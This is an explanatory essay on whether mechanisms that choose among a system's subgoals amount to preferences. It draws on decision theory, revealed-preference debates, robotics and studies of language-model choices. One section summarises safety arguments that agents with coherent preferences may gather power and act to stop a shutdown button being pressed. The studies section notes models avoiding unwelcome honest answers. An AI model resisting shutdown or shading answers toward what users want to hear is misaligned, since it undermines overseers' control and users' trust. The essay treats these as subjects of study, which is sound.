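# Does choosing among subgoals amount to having preferences?

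## The question and the terms it uses

An arbitration mechanism is whatever determines which of a system's subgoals controls its next action or receives a resource that cannot serve them all. Any machine with more than one job has one, from a robot vacuum cleaner to a software agent with a list of errands. It is less clear whether having one amounts to having preferences. Preferences show up when someone takes one thing over another, which seems to favor a yes, but a kitchen rota also determines who washes up on Tuesday, and nobody thinks the rota has preferences. The answer depends largely on what "preference" means, and economists, philosophers and engineers mean several things by it.

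A warehouse robot might have three subgoals: recharging its battery, delivering parcels to the loading bay, and clearing an aisle where a pallet has fallen. It has one set of wheels and one gripper, so it can serve only one subgoal at a time. When its battery is at 30 per cent, six parcels are waiting and the aisle is blocked, it has to select one. Roboticists call this the action selection or behaviour selection problem. Scheutz and Andronache's *Architectural Mechanisms for Dynamic Changes of Behavior Selection Strategies in Behavior-Based Systems* defines behaviour selection as one set of components losing control of the wheels and arms and another set gaining it, with no mention of wanting.

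### Goals and what they are for

A subgoal is a condition a system works towards as part of a larger task, which for the robot is keeping goods moving through the building. Some subgoals are conditions to bring about once, like having a parcel in the loading bay, and others are conditions to maintain. Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot with a low battery in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, a software design that stores an agent's information, goals and current commitments separately.) Programmers often write only a rule that sends the robot to the charger when the battery runs low. The rule serves a goal, which Bordini and colleagues phrase as "keep the battery level not lower than some threshold", but the running program has no record of that goal, which exists only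 in the designer's mind.

An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because achieving it helps with something else. A final goal, which forum writers often call a "terminal goal", is one it pursues for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) counts something as a means to an end if it causes the end, forms part of it, fulfils a precondition for it, or stops something that would prevent it. The robot's subgoals fit this list rather well. Delivering a parcel is part of moving the goods, charging the battery fulfils a precondition for moving them, and clearing an aisle removes an obstacle.

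"Subgoal" and "instrumental goal" still differ in meaning. "Subgoal" describes a condition's place in a task, while "instrumental" describes the reason for pursuing it. A robot can have charging as a subgoal even if nothing inside it connects charging with parcels. The final goal, and the reasoning from it to charging, may then belong to the warehouse's engineers rather than to the robot.

### Preference, utility, policy and reward

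A preference relation ranks one option as better than, worse than or equally as good as another. Decision theorists build it from a single comparison, "at least as preferable as". If a full battery is at least as preferable as six delivered parcels, it ranks strictly higher unless the reverse also holds, in which case the two rank equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from two conditions on such a relation.

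A preference relation is complete if, for every pair of options, it ranks one above the other or ranks them as tied. A relation that does neither for delivered parcels and a clear aisle is incomplete. A relation is transitive if A ranks above C whenever A ranks above B and B ranks above C. An arbitration mechanism can violate transitivity by using different criteria for different pairs. Suppose the robot ranks charging above delivering based on the battery level each leaves, delivering above clearing based on the number of late parcels, and clearing above charging based on driving distance, because the fallen pallet is close by. These rankings form a cycle, so the relation is not transitive.

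A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes ranked higher. For a finite set of outcomes, such a function exists exactly when the preference relation is complete and transitive. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2 and 1 represent the robot's ranking as well as 90, 5 and 0 do.

When outcomes are uncertain, the distances between the utility numbers matter as well as their order. Suppose a punctual delivery has utility 1 and being stranded with a flat battery has utility 0. Charging first makes the delivery late, which has a utility somewhere in between. That utility is set by the gamble between the other two outcomes that ranks equal to a guaranteed late delivery. If the gamble is a three-in-four chance of punctual delivery and a one-in-four chance of stranding, late delivery has utility ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = ¾. This weighted average is the gamble's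 expected utility. A robot that maximises expected utility on this scale sets off without charging when its chance of arriving on time is above three in four, and otherwise charges first.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a preference relation over gambles meets four conditions, including completeness and transitivity, then some utility function ranks the gambles in the same order by expected utility. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes such a relation as behaving "as if" it were maximising expected utility. The theorem does not require an agent to calculate expected utilities.

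A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the chance of each action, in every situation. All of the robot's behavior, including arbitration, forms one policy. Levine lets a policy depend on the whole history of what the agent has seen and done. Some arbitration needs that history, because a robot that takes its subgoals in turn cannot tell which one is next just by looking at the warehouse.

The terms "reward" and "value" come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Reward is the score the system receives at a step, and value is the total future reward it can expect from a state. Suppose the engineers give the robot one point per delivered parcel and nothing for charging. If the robot is beside the charger with 5 per cent of its battery left, its state has a value of nearly six, because it can charge and then deliver all six parcels.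 If it is at the far end of the building with the same charge, the value is near zero. The robot has not yet earned any reward in either case. Levine warns against treating the engineers' reward function as the finished robot's utility function, because a system trained on a reward often does not pursue that reward in use, especially where conditions differ from those in training.

### Kinds of arbitration mechanism

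Six kinds of mechanism cover most of the field.

- Under fixed priority, the subgoals stand in a set order and the robot serves the highest one that needs attention, say charging before parcels and parcels before the aisle.
- When subgoals take turns, control passes from one to the next on a schedule, whatever state the others are in.
- Under earliest deadline first, a parcel due at 9.20 beats an aisle due to be clear by ten.
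- In voting, the program module for each subgoal casts votes for or against the available actions, and an arbiter acts on the result.
- When the mechanism adds up scores, each module gives every action a number, and the action with the highest total goes ahead.
- A learned selector takes its rule from training, for example by reinforcement learning, instead of from a programmer.

Working systems combine different ways of choosing. *Real-Time BDI Agents* (Traldi, Bruschetti and colleagues, 2022) describes software agents whose goals each have a priority and a deadline. An agent selects the highest-priority goals whose starting conditions are met, then orders the resulting low-level tasks by a scheduling policy such as earliest deadline first.

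Taking turns has a theory of its own. *Lifeworld Analysis* treats it as a function that picks, in each state, which of two goals' policies will act. If the function is fair, so that each policy gets to run within a finite time, and if the two goals do not interfere with each other, the agent reaches both. The proof uses no ranking of the goals. (The warehouse robot falls a little outside it, since every delivery drains the battery.)

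Scheutz and Andronache draw a distinction that matters for the question of preference, between competitive and cooperative selection. In competitive selection, such as fixed priority, one behaviour controls the motors. Cooperative selection merges the outputs of several behaviours into one command. *Using Voting Technique in Mobile Robot Behavior Coordination* describes a cooperative arbiter that looks for a Pareto-optimal action, meaning one where no alternative does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Merging can also go wrong. If a robot could drive either left or down, adding the two commands sends it diagonally, possibly into a shelf.

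The other division is between implicit and explicit selection. Selection is implicit when the wiring alone determines the outcome, as when the charging circuit can block the delivery circuit's signals, and explicit when a special component does the selecting. An explicit selector need not weigh the options. The general BDI program of Bordini and colleagues calls a programmer-supplied function to pick the commitment that the agent acts on next. That function could estimate the consequences of each candidate or just take the next one on a list. *The utility function method for behaviour selection in autonomous robots* (2010) presents one of the more deliberate designs, in which utility functions are part of the selection method itself, so an outside observer doesn't have to supply them.

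### Three readings of one claim

The claim at issue is that any mechanism for choosing among subgoals gives the system preferences. The word "any" makes it a strong claim. It is easy to grant for a robot that predicts what each errand would lead to, scores the predictions on a fixed scale and takes the best. But the claim also covers wiring, rotas and coin tosses, and one mechanism without preferences would be enough to refute it. What would count as such a mechanism depends on which of three things the claim asserts:

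1. The description reading: someone can describe the system as maximising a utility function.
2. The ranking reading: the system's choices follow one consistent ranking of its options.
3. The comparison reading: the system contains a comparison of outcomes, and that comparison guides its choices.

The description and ranking readings differ in what gets ranked, even though every complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options can be represented by a utility function, and every utility function over those options gives such a ranking. On the description reading, the utility function may range over anything, including entire histories of the robot's movements, and whoever writes it may choose it after watching the robot. The ranking reading requires a ranking of recognisable options, such as delivering and clearing, and this ranking must stay the same from one occasion to the next.

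A robot that follows a fixed rota satisfies the description reading but not the comparison reading. Starting at nine o'clock, it charges for twenty minutes, delivers parcels for twenty, clears the aisle for twenty, and starts again. Its mechanism is a clock and a counter that steps from one to three and repeats. A utility function can assign 1 to every history in which the robot always serves the subgoal whose turn it is, and 0 to every other history. The rota scores 1, the maximum, so the robot maximises a utility function and the description reading holds. The comparison reading fails because nothing in the robot represents a delivered parcel or a flat battery as better or worse than anything else.

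On the ranking reading, the answer depends on how the options are described. At 9.25 the robot delivers parcels and leaves the aisle blocked, and at 9.45 it clears the aisle and leaves parcels waiting. It has reversed its ranking if the options are "deliver" and "clear", but not if they are "deliver during the delivery slot" and "clear during the clearing slot".

Conversely, the robot that switched its measure between battery level, lateness and distance compares outcomes every time it chooses but has no consistent ranking, so it has preferences under the comparison reading but not under the ranking reading.

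Watching a robot also doesn't always reveal which kind of machinery is inside. The robot described earlier sets off with parcels only when its chance of arriving is above three in four. If the chance reaches that level at 35 per cent battery in this warehouse, the robot will make the same choices as a second one whose only rule is to drive to the charger at 35 per cent or below, as long as conditions stay the same. Only the first compares a late delivery with a stranding. Even when a robot is known to compare outcomes, its behaviour doesn't settle what its goals are. It might go to the charger early because it gives heavy weight to avoiding a stranding, or because its map overstates the distance to the loading bay. Levine notes that without further assumptions nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its picture of the world from behaviour alone, because many pairings of the two fit the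 same behaviour.

### Why the answer matters

Interest in the question comes largely from AI safety, where consistent preferences are a premise in arguments about which systems will resist correction or seek resources. *There are no coherence theorems* is an essay that rejects one such argument. The argument's first premise is that certain theorems show an agent is liable to waste things it cares about unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. The second is that advanced AI systems will not be wasteful in this way. The conclusion is that these systems will be representable as expected utility maximisers, and it is usually followed by the claim that such agents are likely to gather power and fight attempts to shut them down.

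The philosopher Elliott Thornley's theorems about shutdown buttons also start from preferences. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists six assumptions behind the main result, including transitivity and menu-independence. Menu-independence means that if the robot ranks charging above delivering, adding the aisle as an option must not reverse that ranking. An agent that meets all six assumptions, and prefers what it expects if the button is not pressed to what it expects if it is, will reliably act to prevent the pressing. According to the summary of *The Law of Stop* (2026), the qualities that make an agent useful, such as patience and discrimination among options, can strengthen its incentive to interfere with the button. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, would give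 up completeness, so that a safe system has gaps in its ranking.

If every arbitration mechanism implied a consistent ranking, some of these premises would need little further argument for any AI agent with a to-do list. The utility function for the rota does not establish them, because it scores histories by the actions in them, whereas Thornley assumes an agent that cares only about the results of its actions around the button, not the actions themselves.

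Thorstad thinks these arguments need much more support and finds a gap in them that directly concerns arbitration. Staying switched on may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with the whole set, so predicting what the agent will do requires knowing all its goals, their weights, and the criteria it uses to balance goals that conflict. Staying switched on would help the warehouse robot with its six waiting parcels, but whether it drives away when an engineer reaches for the switch depends on its other goals and on the mechanism that decides between them.

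## What counts as a preference, and what choices can show

Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1930s, mostly with consumers in mind, about whether a preference is just a pattern in a system's choices or something inside the system that produces them. On the first view, an arbitration mechanism has preferences once its choices are regular enough. On the second, observing a robot's choices isn't enough to show that it has preferences, and we also have to examine its internal workings.

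### Preference as a pattern of choices

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson set out to describe consumers without mentioning utility, which most economists then considered unmeasurable. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, recounts how Samuelson tried to derive the standard theory's implications for demand from observable restrictions on choice alone. Under the best-known restriction, the weak axiom of revealed preference, an agent that picks x when y is available never picks y when x is available. A warehouse robot breaks the axiom if it delivers parcels when it could clear the aisle and later clears the aisle when it could deliver parcels, at least if "deliver" and "clear" correctly describe its options.

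Later economists brought utility back. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proved that Samuelson's approach and utility theory have the same implications for demand under further restrictions on choice. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite record of choices. Economists now fit such a function to observed choices and use it to predict others. Beck distinguishes these tools from a claim about what preferences are, namely that "this agent prefers x to y" just means that the agent would choose x in certain circumstances where y is available.

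Defining preferences only in terms of choices is attractive because the definition is general. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, points out that people choose out of habit, impulse, obligation and calculation, and that researchers have applied decision theory fruitfully to rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs from that of humans. Such a definition covers all these cases, and by the same reasoning it covers robots.

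The usual objection is that choices don't show preferences unless the observer also knows the agent's beliefs. In an example Beck takes from Thoma, Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she believes it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will make bad predictions about what she eats next. The warehouse robot with the faulty map poses the same problem.

Thoma accepts part of the complaint in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020). She argues that the description of the options may include the agent's beliefs, while the preference itself remains a matter of choice. As Beck explains, Thoma requires the description to fit what the agent believes about its actions and their consequences, and to include any perceived feature whose presence or absence would change the choice. Sam's option is then "a spoonful of avocado cream", which resolves the puzzle.

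Under Thoma's second condition, the time slot is also part of the options for the robot that follows a rota, because the slot changes what that robot does. If the robot's clock reading counts as something it believes, or at least registers, then the robot has consistent preferences on Thoma's account.

Beck objects that the obvious explanation for why a description should include exactly those features that would change the choice is that the agent's motives track them. If so, Thoma's second condition still relies on motives. This seems right about Sam. But the rota is awkward for both philosophers, because its clock changes what the robot does and no motive tracks the clock. Thoma's condition differs from asking about motives only because it also includes features that have nothing to do with wanting.

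Another complaint is that a preference can't explain choices if it is just a pattern in them. If a diner's preference for vegetarian food is just her pattern of choosing it, then using that preference to explain why she chose falafel amounts to saying that she chose it because she chooses it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that the objection relies on the wrong view of explanation. On a unificationist view, explaining means bringing many facts under a few general patterns, and one preference ranking can do that for thousands of meals. This is a fair defence of economics, but it doesn't help determine whether two robots that make the same choices differ in what produces those choices.

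### Menus, manners and rules

Amartya Sen raised a different doubt in "Behaviour and the Concept of Preference" (1973), arguing that people can choose by a rule that departs from their own preferences. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. If both follow a code of never informing, they stay silent, just as they would if each cared about the other's sentence. An observer who infers their preferences from their silence may wrongly conclude that they care about each other. A defender of revealed preference can consistently answer that the economist's word "preference" covers codes as well as concern for others, but must then give up the idea that choices reveal what someone wants.

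Twenty years later, in "Internal Consistency of Choice", Sen argued that nobody can tell whether two choices are consistent without looking outside the choices. A polite guest takes nothing from a basket with one apple, but takes an apple if the basket holds two. The guest has ranked taking no apple above taking one, and then the reverse. Dietrich and List, an economist and a philosopher, use a similar case. Someone who always takes the second-largest piece of cake violates the weak axiom. Offered a large, a medium and a small piece, this person takes the medium one, but takes the small one when only the medium and the small remain.

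In Sen's other example, an acquaintance invites you to tea, and you would rather go than stay at home. If the invitation is to tea or cocaine, you may decide to stay at home because you have learned something about the host. The same can happen with a robot. If a blocked aisle appears as a third job on its list, the drive to the loading bay may be longer, which would make charging first the better plan. Since the robot may change its choice because of new information, an observer needs to know what it learned from the third job before calling the change an inconsistency.

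Choices that seem inconsistent can be made consistent by redescribing the options, for example by treating "the last apple" and "one of two apples" as different things. But if there were no limit on redescription, any sequence of choices could be made consistent, and consistency would not be evidence of preference. The limit could come from the agent's beliefs, motives or machinery.

### Preference as an evaluation

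The philosopher Daniel Hausman treats preferences as states of mind, in which an agent prefers a to b when it judges a to be better after weighing everything relevant. Sam mistook the wasabi for something else, so she never preferred wasabi, and we can infer her evaluation from her choice only if we know what she thought was on the spoon. Because the evaluation already includes everything relevant, nobody knowingly chooses against a preference in this sense, and the guest who leaves the last apple prefers to leave it.

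Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that preferences are as real as electrons and other unobservable things in physics. On this view, choices are evidence for preferences, just as a track in a detector is evidence for a particle.

Thoma objects that people rarely have evaluations as detailed as decision theory needs. Her example is someone who drinks coffee on an ordinary day and tea before an important meeting. For a single consistent ranking to cover both choices, it must rank options such as "coffee on a day without a meeting". But the person reaching for the coffee just likes coffee and has formed no attitude about days without meetings. If a preference must be a considered judgement about options described in such detail, people make most everyday choices without one.

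Beck replies that the preference can be the whole mechanism that leads to coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings, including parts that never reach consciousness. This does more than relabel the choices, because a claim about the mechanism can fit every choice so far and still be wrong. Suppose an observer sees the drinker only on quiet days and infers a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea. The function fits all the observed choices but misdescribes the mechanism, which will become clear when the drinker chooses tea before the first important meeting. A change of conditions would also distinguish the two robots that both drive to the charger at 35 per cent battery. If somebody shortens the route, only the robot that compares outcomes will start to leave later.

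### Dispositions and roles

Beck's reply relies on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever it is made of. On this view, anything that turns beliefs about the options into choices in the right way would be a preference, whether it is implemented in neurons or in code. Francesco Guala's "Preferences: neither behavioural nor mental" (2019) similarly proposes that preferences are dispositions to choose that depend on beliefs and can have different underlying mechanisms.

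Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour can be predicted reliably and in detail by assuming that it has them and acts sensibly on them. He called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. In his view, there is no further fact to discover about whether the system has beliefs and desires.

Critics answer that the stance works on nearly anything. A thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "believes" that it is colder. Dennett accepted the thermostat as a minimal case and thought it differed from a person in degree. The stance is useful where a simpler description would miss something. We can predict a thermostat's behavior just as well by knowing that it closes the circuit below 20 degrees as by saying what it wants. Predicting a chess program's next move from a list of its circuits would take an enormous calculation, but we can often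 predict it in a second by assuming that the program is trying to protect its queen. We can therefore test an arbitration mechanism by asking whether a simpler description would miss something, though the test has no sharp cutoff, because how much the stance adds depends partly on how well the observer knows the machine.

### Goals as preferences

Planning programs usually have goals instead of rankings of outcomes, and a goal only divides outcomes into those that satisfy it and those that do not. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, connect goals to rankings by defining a goal as a condition whose achievement the agent prefers, other things equal. We can describe each outcome as a pair (g, r), where g records whether the condition holds and r covers everything else the agent cares about. The condition is a goal if (g, r) ranks at least as high as (not g, r) for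 every r that can occur with both. Other things must be equal because an outcome that satisfies a goal can still be worse than one that does not. Their hungry monkey has the goal of getting bananas, but an outcome in which it gets them and slips on a peel may well be worse than one without bananas.

Under this definition, the warehouse robot's goals rank some outcomes but leave others unranked. Suppose the goals are a charged battery, delivered parcels and a clear aisle, with everything else fixed. Each goal is either met or not, so there are eight possible outcomes and 28 pairs. The goals rank one outcome above another only when it meets every goal that the other meets and at least one more. This rule ranks 19 pairs. The remaining nine are trade-offs, such as a charged battery with no parcels delivered against delivered parcels and a flat battery. These are the cases that call for arbitration.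 Wellman and Doyle note that a designer who wants a unique rational choice has to add information about the relative strength of competing goals. An arbitration mechanism may contain that information, or it may choose without it.

Some of a robot's subgoals aren't goals in this sense. In one of Wellman and Doyle's examples, wearing a raincoat is better than not wearing one in the rain and worse in dry weather, so neither is a goal under the natural description of the outcomes. Similarly, standing at the charger is useful when the battery is low and a waste of time when it is full. Part of a compound goal can also fail to be a goal by itself. If the task is to have the bay door open and the parcel outside, opening the door without moving the parcel may only let the rain in.

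A more serious limit is that the definition starts from a complete ranking and picks out which conditions count as goals under it, so a goal on a program's list doesn't prove that the program has the ranking. The ranking may exist only in the designer's head. Wellman and Doyle could reply that they wanted a standard for checking whether a planner acts sensibly, and that the designer's ranking is good enough for that. They also set aside the fact that adopting a goal involves some commitment to pursuing it, which is different from thinking it desirable. That commitment matters for schedulers.

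### Five marks of a preference

These accounts disagree about what is essential, but the arguments over them keep coming back to the same features:

- **Comparison.** The system weighs one option against another.
- **Outcomes.** It compares what the options would lead to, rather than their labels or their places in a list.
- **Stability.** The ranking holds across menus and settings, apart from changes that new information would justify.
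- **Information.** If the system learns that an option leads somewhere else, its choice changes to match.
- **Causation.** The comparison brings about the choice.

For someone who thinks that preferences are patterns of choice, stability is enough. Hausman's account requires a comparison that takes in everything relevant, while functionalists mostly emphasize information and causation. The marks come in degrees, and people regularly fall short on stability without anyone concluding that they have no preferences. The marks are more useful for describing what a given system has and lacks than for deciding whether it qualifies as having preferences.

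In a thermostat, a difference between the reading and the set temperature causes the heating circuit to close. But the thermostat only compares a reading with a number and doesn't compare possible outcomes. It also responds to very little information. If there is a warm lamp next to the sensor, the heating stays off while the room freezes, and the circuit closes at the same reading whether or not the boiler works.

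A system can be consistent without having any preference about what happens. In a shop with a ticket queue, the clerk serves the lowest number first, so the system has a complete and transitive ranking of its customers. The ranking is stable, because a new arrival never changes the order of the people already waiting, and it causes the order of service. But it has no connection to outcomes. If the customer with ticket 60 faints, the clerk still serves ticket 41 next.

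The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell with no neurons that creeps towards food and away from light, does almost the reverse. In "Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism", Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman (2011) let it choose among food patches that differed in quality and in exposure to light, which is harmful to it, so richer food could come with more light. When it chose between two patches, its choices formed a transitive ranking. But adding a third, inferior patch increased its preference for one of the original two. The inferior patch had no obvious bearing on the quality of the others, so this looks like a real failure of stability rather than a case like Sen's invitation to tea.

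Latty and Beekman interpret the slime mould's unstable choices as a sign that it values each patch relative to the others instead of giving each a fixed value. The slime mould also responds to features that matter to its survival, and these responses determine where it grows. Its choices can't show whether it represents an outcome or only reacts to chemicals and light at its edge. Even so, it comes closer to having preferences than the ticket queue does, despite being less consistent.

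### Language models that choose

Large language models are a harder case than any of these, because no programmer wrote the rule by which they select one thing over another. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which of two states of the world they would prefer, drawing on 500 short descriptions such as "You receive a pet parrot". They presented each pair in both orders and treated the answers as noisy. In their statistical model, each outcome x has a utility that varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the chance that the language model picks x over y is

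Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two averages lie 1 apart and each variance is ½, for example, the model picks the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". The low rate of cycles can't support that conclusion, because choosing an outcome did not bring it about.

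Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models pairs of tasks and told them to pick one and then do it, so the choice had a consequence. One experiment offered two versions of the same job, one twice as long as the other. Some jobs were tedious, like sorting words alphabetically or converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, and some were creative, like writing crossword clues. Another experiment used 200 Quora-style questions, arranged into 900 pairs for each model. The third used 180 work tasks from nine industry sectors, drawn from the GDPval benchmark. In that experiment, the researchers cut off each response at 300 tokens to save money, but the models had no information about this limit when they chose.

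When tedious and creative tasks called for the same length of output, the models picked the shorter version of the tedious task more often, and this difference was larger in more capable models. Nearly all of them ranked highest the questions that Wang and colleagues had built from models' unconstrained writing, which tended towards abstract reflection. All 20 ranked requests for product recommendations and ethical judgements low. A model's favourite kind of question typically scored more than 600 points above its least favourite on a chess-style rating, enough to be chosen over it 97 times in 100. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would probably not want to hear.

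This is good evidence of comparison. It is also some evidence that the content of the work matters, not just its length, although the labels "tedious" and "creative" may stand in for some other difference between the tasks. It is less clear whether a model has a real stake in doing the task. Wang and colleagues liken their design to experiments in which people receive what they choose. A person who picks a dull job then experiences the dullness, but nobody knows whether anything similar happens in a language model. Wang and colleagues take no position on this and use "preference" to mean a stable disposition to choose.

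They also found fewer cycles in more capable models. On the Quora-style questions, the correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its rate of cycles was −0.67. Part of this correlation comes from position bias. Some models tend to pick whichever task appears in a certain position, and Wang and colleagues shuffled the positions at random. A model that always took the first task would in effect choose between tasks at random and produce cycles a quarter of the time, like the coin tosser. The paper's preference ratings correct for position, but its count of cycles uses the raw choices.

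Excluding the models with a strong position bias weakens the correlation to −0.60 on the questions, with 14 models left. On the GDPval tasks it weakens to −0.25 with 13 models, which is indistinguishable from no relationship. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures because they consider cyclical choices incoherent whatever produces them. This is reasonable for measuring how consistently a model behaves. But some of the weaker models were partly responding to position, which matters a good deal when asking whether a model chooses by comparing the tasks. The improvement with capability may come partly from models starting to attend to the options, rather than from their rankings becoming more orderly.

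*Social Priors* (2026) adapts the design to remove some of this trouble, running every pair in both orders and letting the model opt out of both tasks. Most of the other evidence comes from choices between two options. Such choices can reveal cycles, but they can't show whether adding a third task would change a model's ranking of the first two, as adding a third patch did for the slime mould. That remains largely untested in these studies.

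### Beliefs and costs in diagnosis

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, measured models' beliefs and choices separately. They gave four models simplified medical cases from four areas, including heart disease and infant crying. In one conversation, they asked for the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer. They then worked out which penalties for false alarms, missed illnesses and deferrals would best explain the decisions, given the stated probabilities.

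Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and ½ for deferring. If the probability of illness is 0.3, diagnosing it has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and ruling it out 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so deferring is best. At 0.6, the expected penalty for diagnosing falls to 0.4, and diagnosing becomes best. A model that has stable penalties and uses its beliefs sensibly should switch options at the probabilities where the best option changes.

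The fitted costs matched between 61 and 82 per cent of the decisions, depending on the model. Some of that agreement was easy to get, because several models deferred nearly every time in some areas, and a very low cost of deferral fits that behaviour whatever the probabilities are. The costs that the models reported when asked matched only 24 to 60 per cent of decisions. On this evidence, a model's account of its own priorities is a poor guide to how it decides.

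Adding a probability to the prompt raised the agreement to between 85 and 100 per cent. It also changed how bad the decisions implied each outcome was, making deferral look worse relative to mistakes. This happened even when the probability was the model's own estimate from the other conversation, which should not alter how bad a missed illness is. The models do respond to information, as the list of marks requires, but their trade-offs change too. This is a worse problem than the imperfect fit for anyone hoping to infer a fixed ranking from a model's choices, because a small change in wording produces a different ranking.

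### Whether the rankings drive anything else

A ranking that explains one kind of choice might have no influence on anything else. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) elicited rankings of 72 possible donation recipients from each of five models, then checked whether the models' other behavior matched. Rankings from pairwise questions agreed closely with those from a single request to order all the recipients, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. The models' advice to users about where to donate also correlated closely with their rankings (0.94 to 0.98), and the models refused more often to advise on recipients they ranked low.

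Donation advice is quite close to the original question, so the match there is less impressive than the numbers suggest. Slama and colleagues ran a harder test of whether a model did better work for recipients it ranked high. They set reading-comprehension questions and told the model that correct answers would win money for a named recipient. Two models scored slightly better for recipients they preferred, by less than one percentage point. One showed a trend in the opposite direction, and two showed no difference. On longer tasks that required tools, none of the five showed a difference, although that test compared only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect. All these results are correlations, so even the positive ones don't establish that the ranking produced the behaviour.

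Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, came closer to isolating the cause by changing only the outcome. They first fitted rankings of outcomes for seven models, and the rankings correctly predicted 94 per cent of choices held back from the fitting. Then they had each model write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations as competition entries. In one version of the prompt, the sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked high if the entry won. In the other, the sponsor would fund one it had ranked low. Language models judged the two entries against each other without knowing which prompt had produced which.

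The entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, about what chance would give. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The models could do better work, since telling them plainly that doing well was important improved it in 25 of the 28 combinations. Neither larger differences in utility nor letting the models reason before writing their essays helped. The models wrote no better with the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives than with no stated outcome.

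So a model can have a steady ranking that governs what it says it would prefer but not how well it works. In people and animals, the two usually go together. In arbitration, then, a selector that reliably picks one job over another needn't belong to a system that tries harder at the job it picked.

Quality did fall in one case, when success would fund something harmful. Those entries won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries for which the prompt named no cause. An outcome can therefore affect the work, but Zhou and Ackerman picked harmful causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid, so the drop may reflect a trained reaction rather than a ranking of outcomes. They also didn't test the newest models, because of the cost. A commenter in the forum discussion *Do LLMs have desires* points out that it is hard to tell a model that lives depend on an essay while keeping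 the task realistic.

Effort may show up in persistence as well as quality. *Value Leakage* (2026) finds that how long models persist at a task that leads to a donation depends on who receives the donation. Persistence is closer to arbitration than quality is, because a system that gives up on one job sooner than another is allocating its time between them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) studies economic games instead. It fits preferences to a model's answers and uses them to predict the outcome of the final round, where there is no later round to plan for. The prediction errors are most consistent for the model's own payoff, while those for the partner's payoff vary with the game and the model.

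## What the order of work reveals

The order in which a system does its jobs can reflect its preferences, as can how long it keeps at each one. If the warehouse robot delivers parcels before it clears the aisle, that may be because parcels matter more. But schedulers also order jobs by due date, duration, time of arrival and risk of failure, and a record of the order alone doesn't show which criterion the scheduler used.

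### An organism with several needs

Economists in the 1950s usually described a chooser as having stable preferences and the ability to work out which action served them best. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, thought no real creature could fit this description. In "A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice" (1955), he concentrated on the chooser's limits. In the sequel, "Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment" (1956), he turned to the chooser's surroundings and asked how little an organism needs to survive.

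Simon's organism starts with a single need, food. It lives on a bare surface scattered with small heaps of food, each enough for one meal. It can see a short way in every direction and store a limited amount of energy. After a meal it rests. When its store runs down, it wanders at random until it sees a heap, then walks straight there and eats. Any heap will do, so it never has to compare them.

To calculate the risk of starvation, Simon replaced the surface with a branching maze. Let p be the share of branch points that hold food, d the number of paths leading on from each point, v the number of moves ahead the organism can see, and H the number of moves it can make between meals. Each move brings dᵛ new points into view. Food at the edge of its vision takes v moves to reach, so the organism must spot some within H − v moves. The chance that it fails is

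(1 − p)^(dᵛ × (H − v)).

Suppose one point in 10,000 has food, ten paths lead on from each point, and the organism can make 100 moves between meals. Its risk of starving before the next meal is about 38 per cent if it sees two moves ahead, but only about 6 in 100,000 if it sees three. Better eyesight therefore helps this organism survive, as better judgement might help another. *Simon’s satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose simulation of the model, also shows that vision and direct movement are important where food is rare.

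An organism with several needs must have some way to choose which to meet first. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, described a version of the mechanism for hunger and thirst. Each drive grows with the hours since the organism last satisfied it, and grows faster if the body stores less of what it needs. When a drive crosses its threshold, it interrupts whatever the organism is doing. Less pressing goals can wait in a queue, and a regular need such as sleep can have a fixed slot in a cycle. Queuing works for any number of needs if together they take a small fraction of the available time and the organism detects each one early enough.

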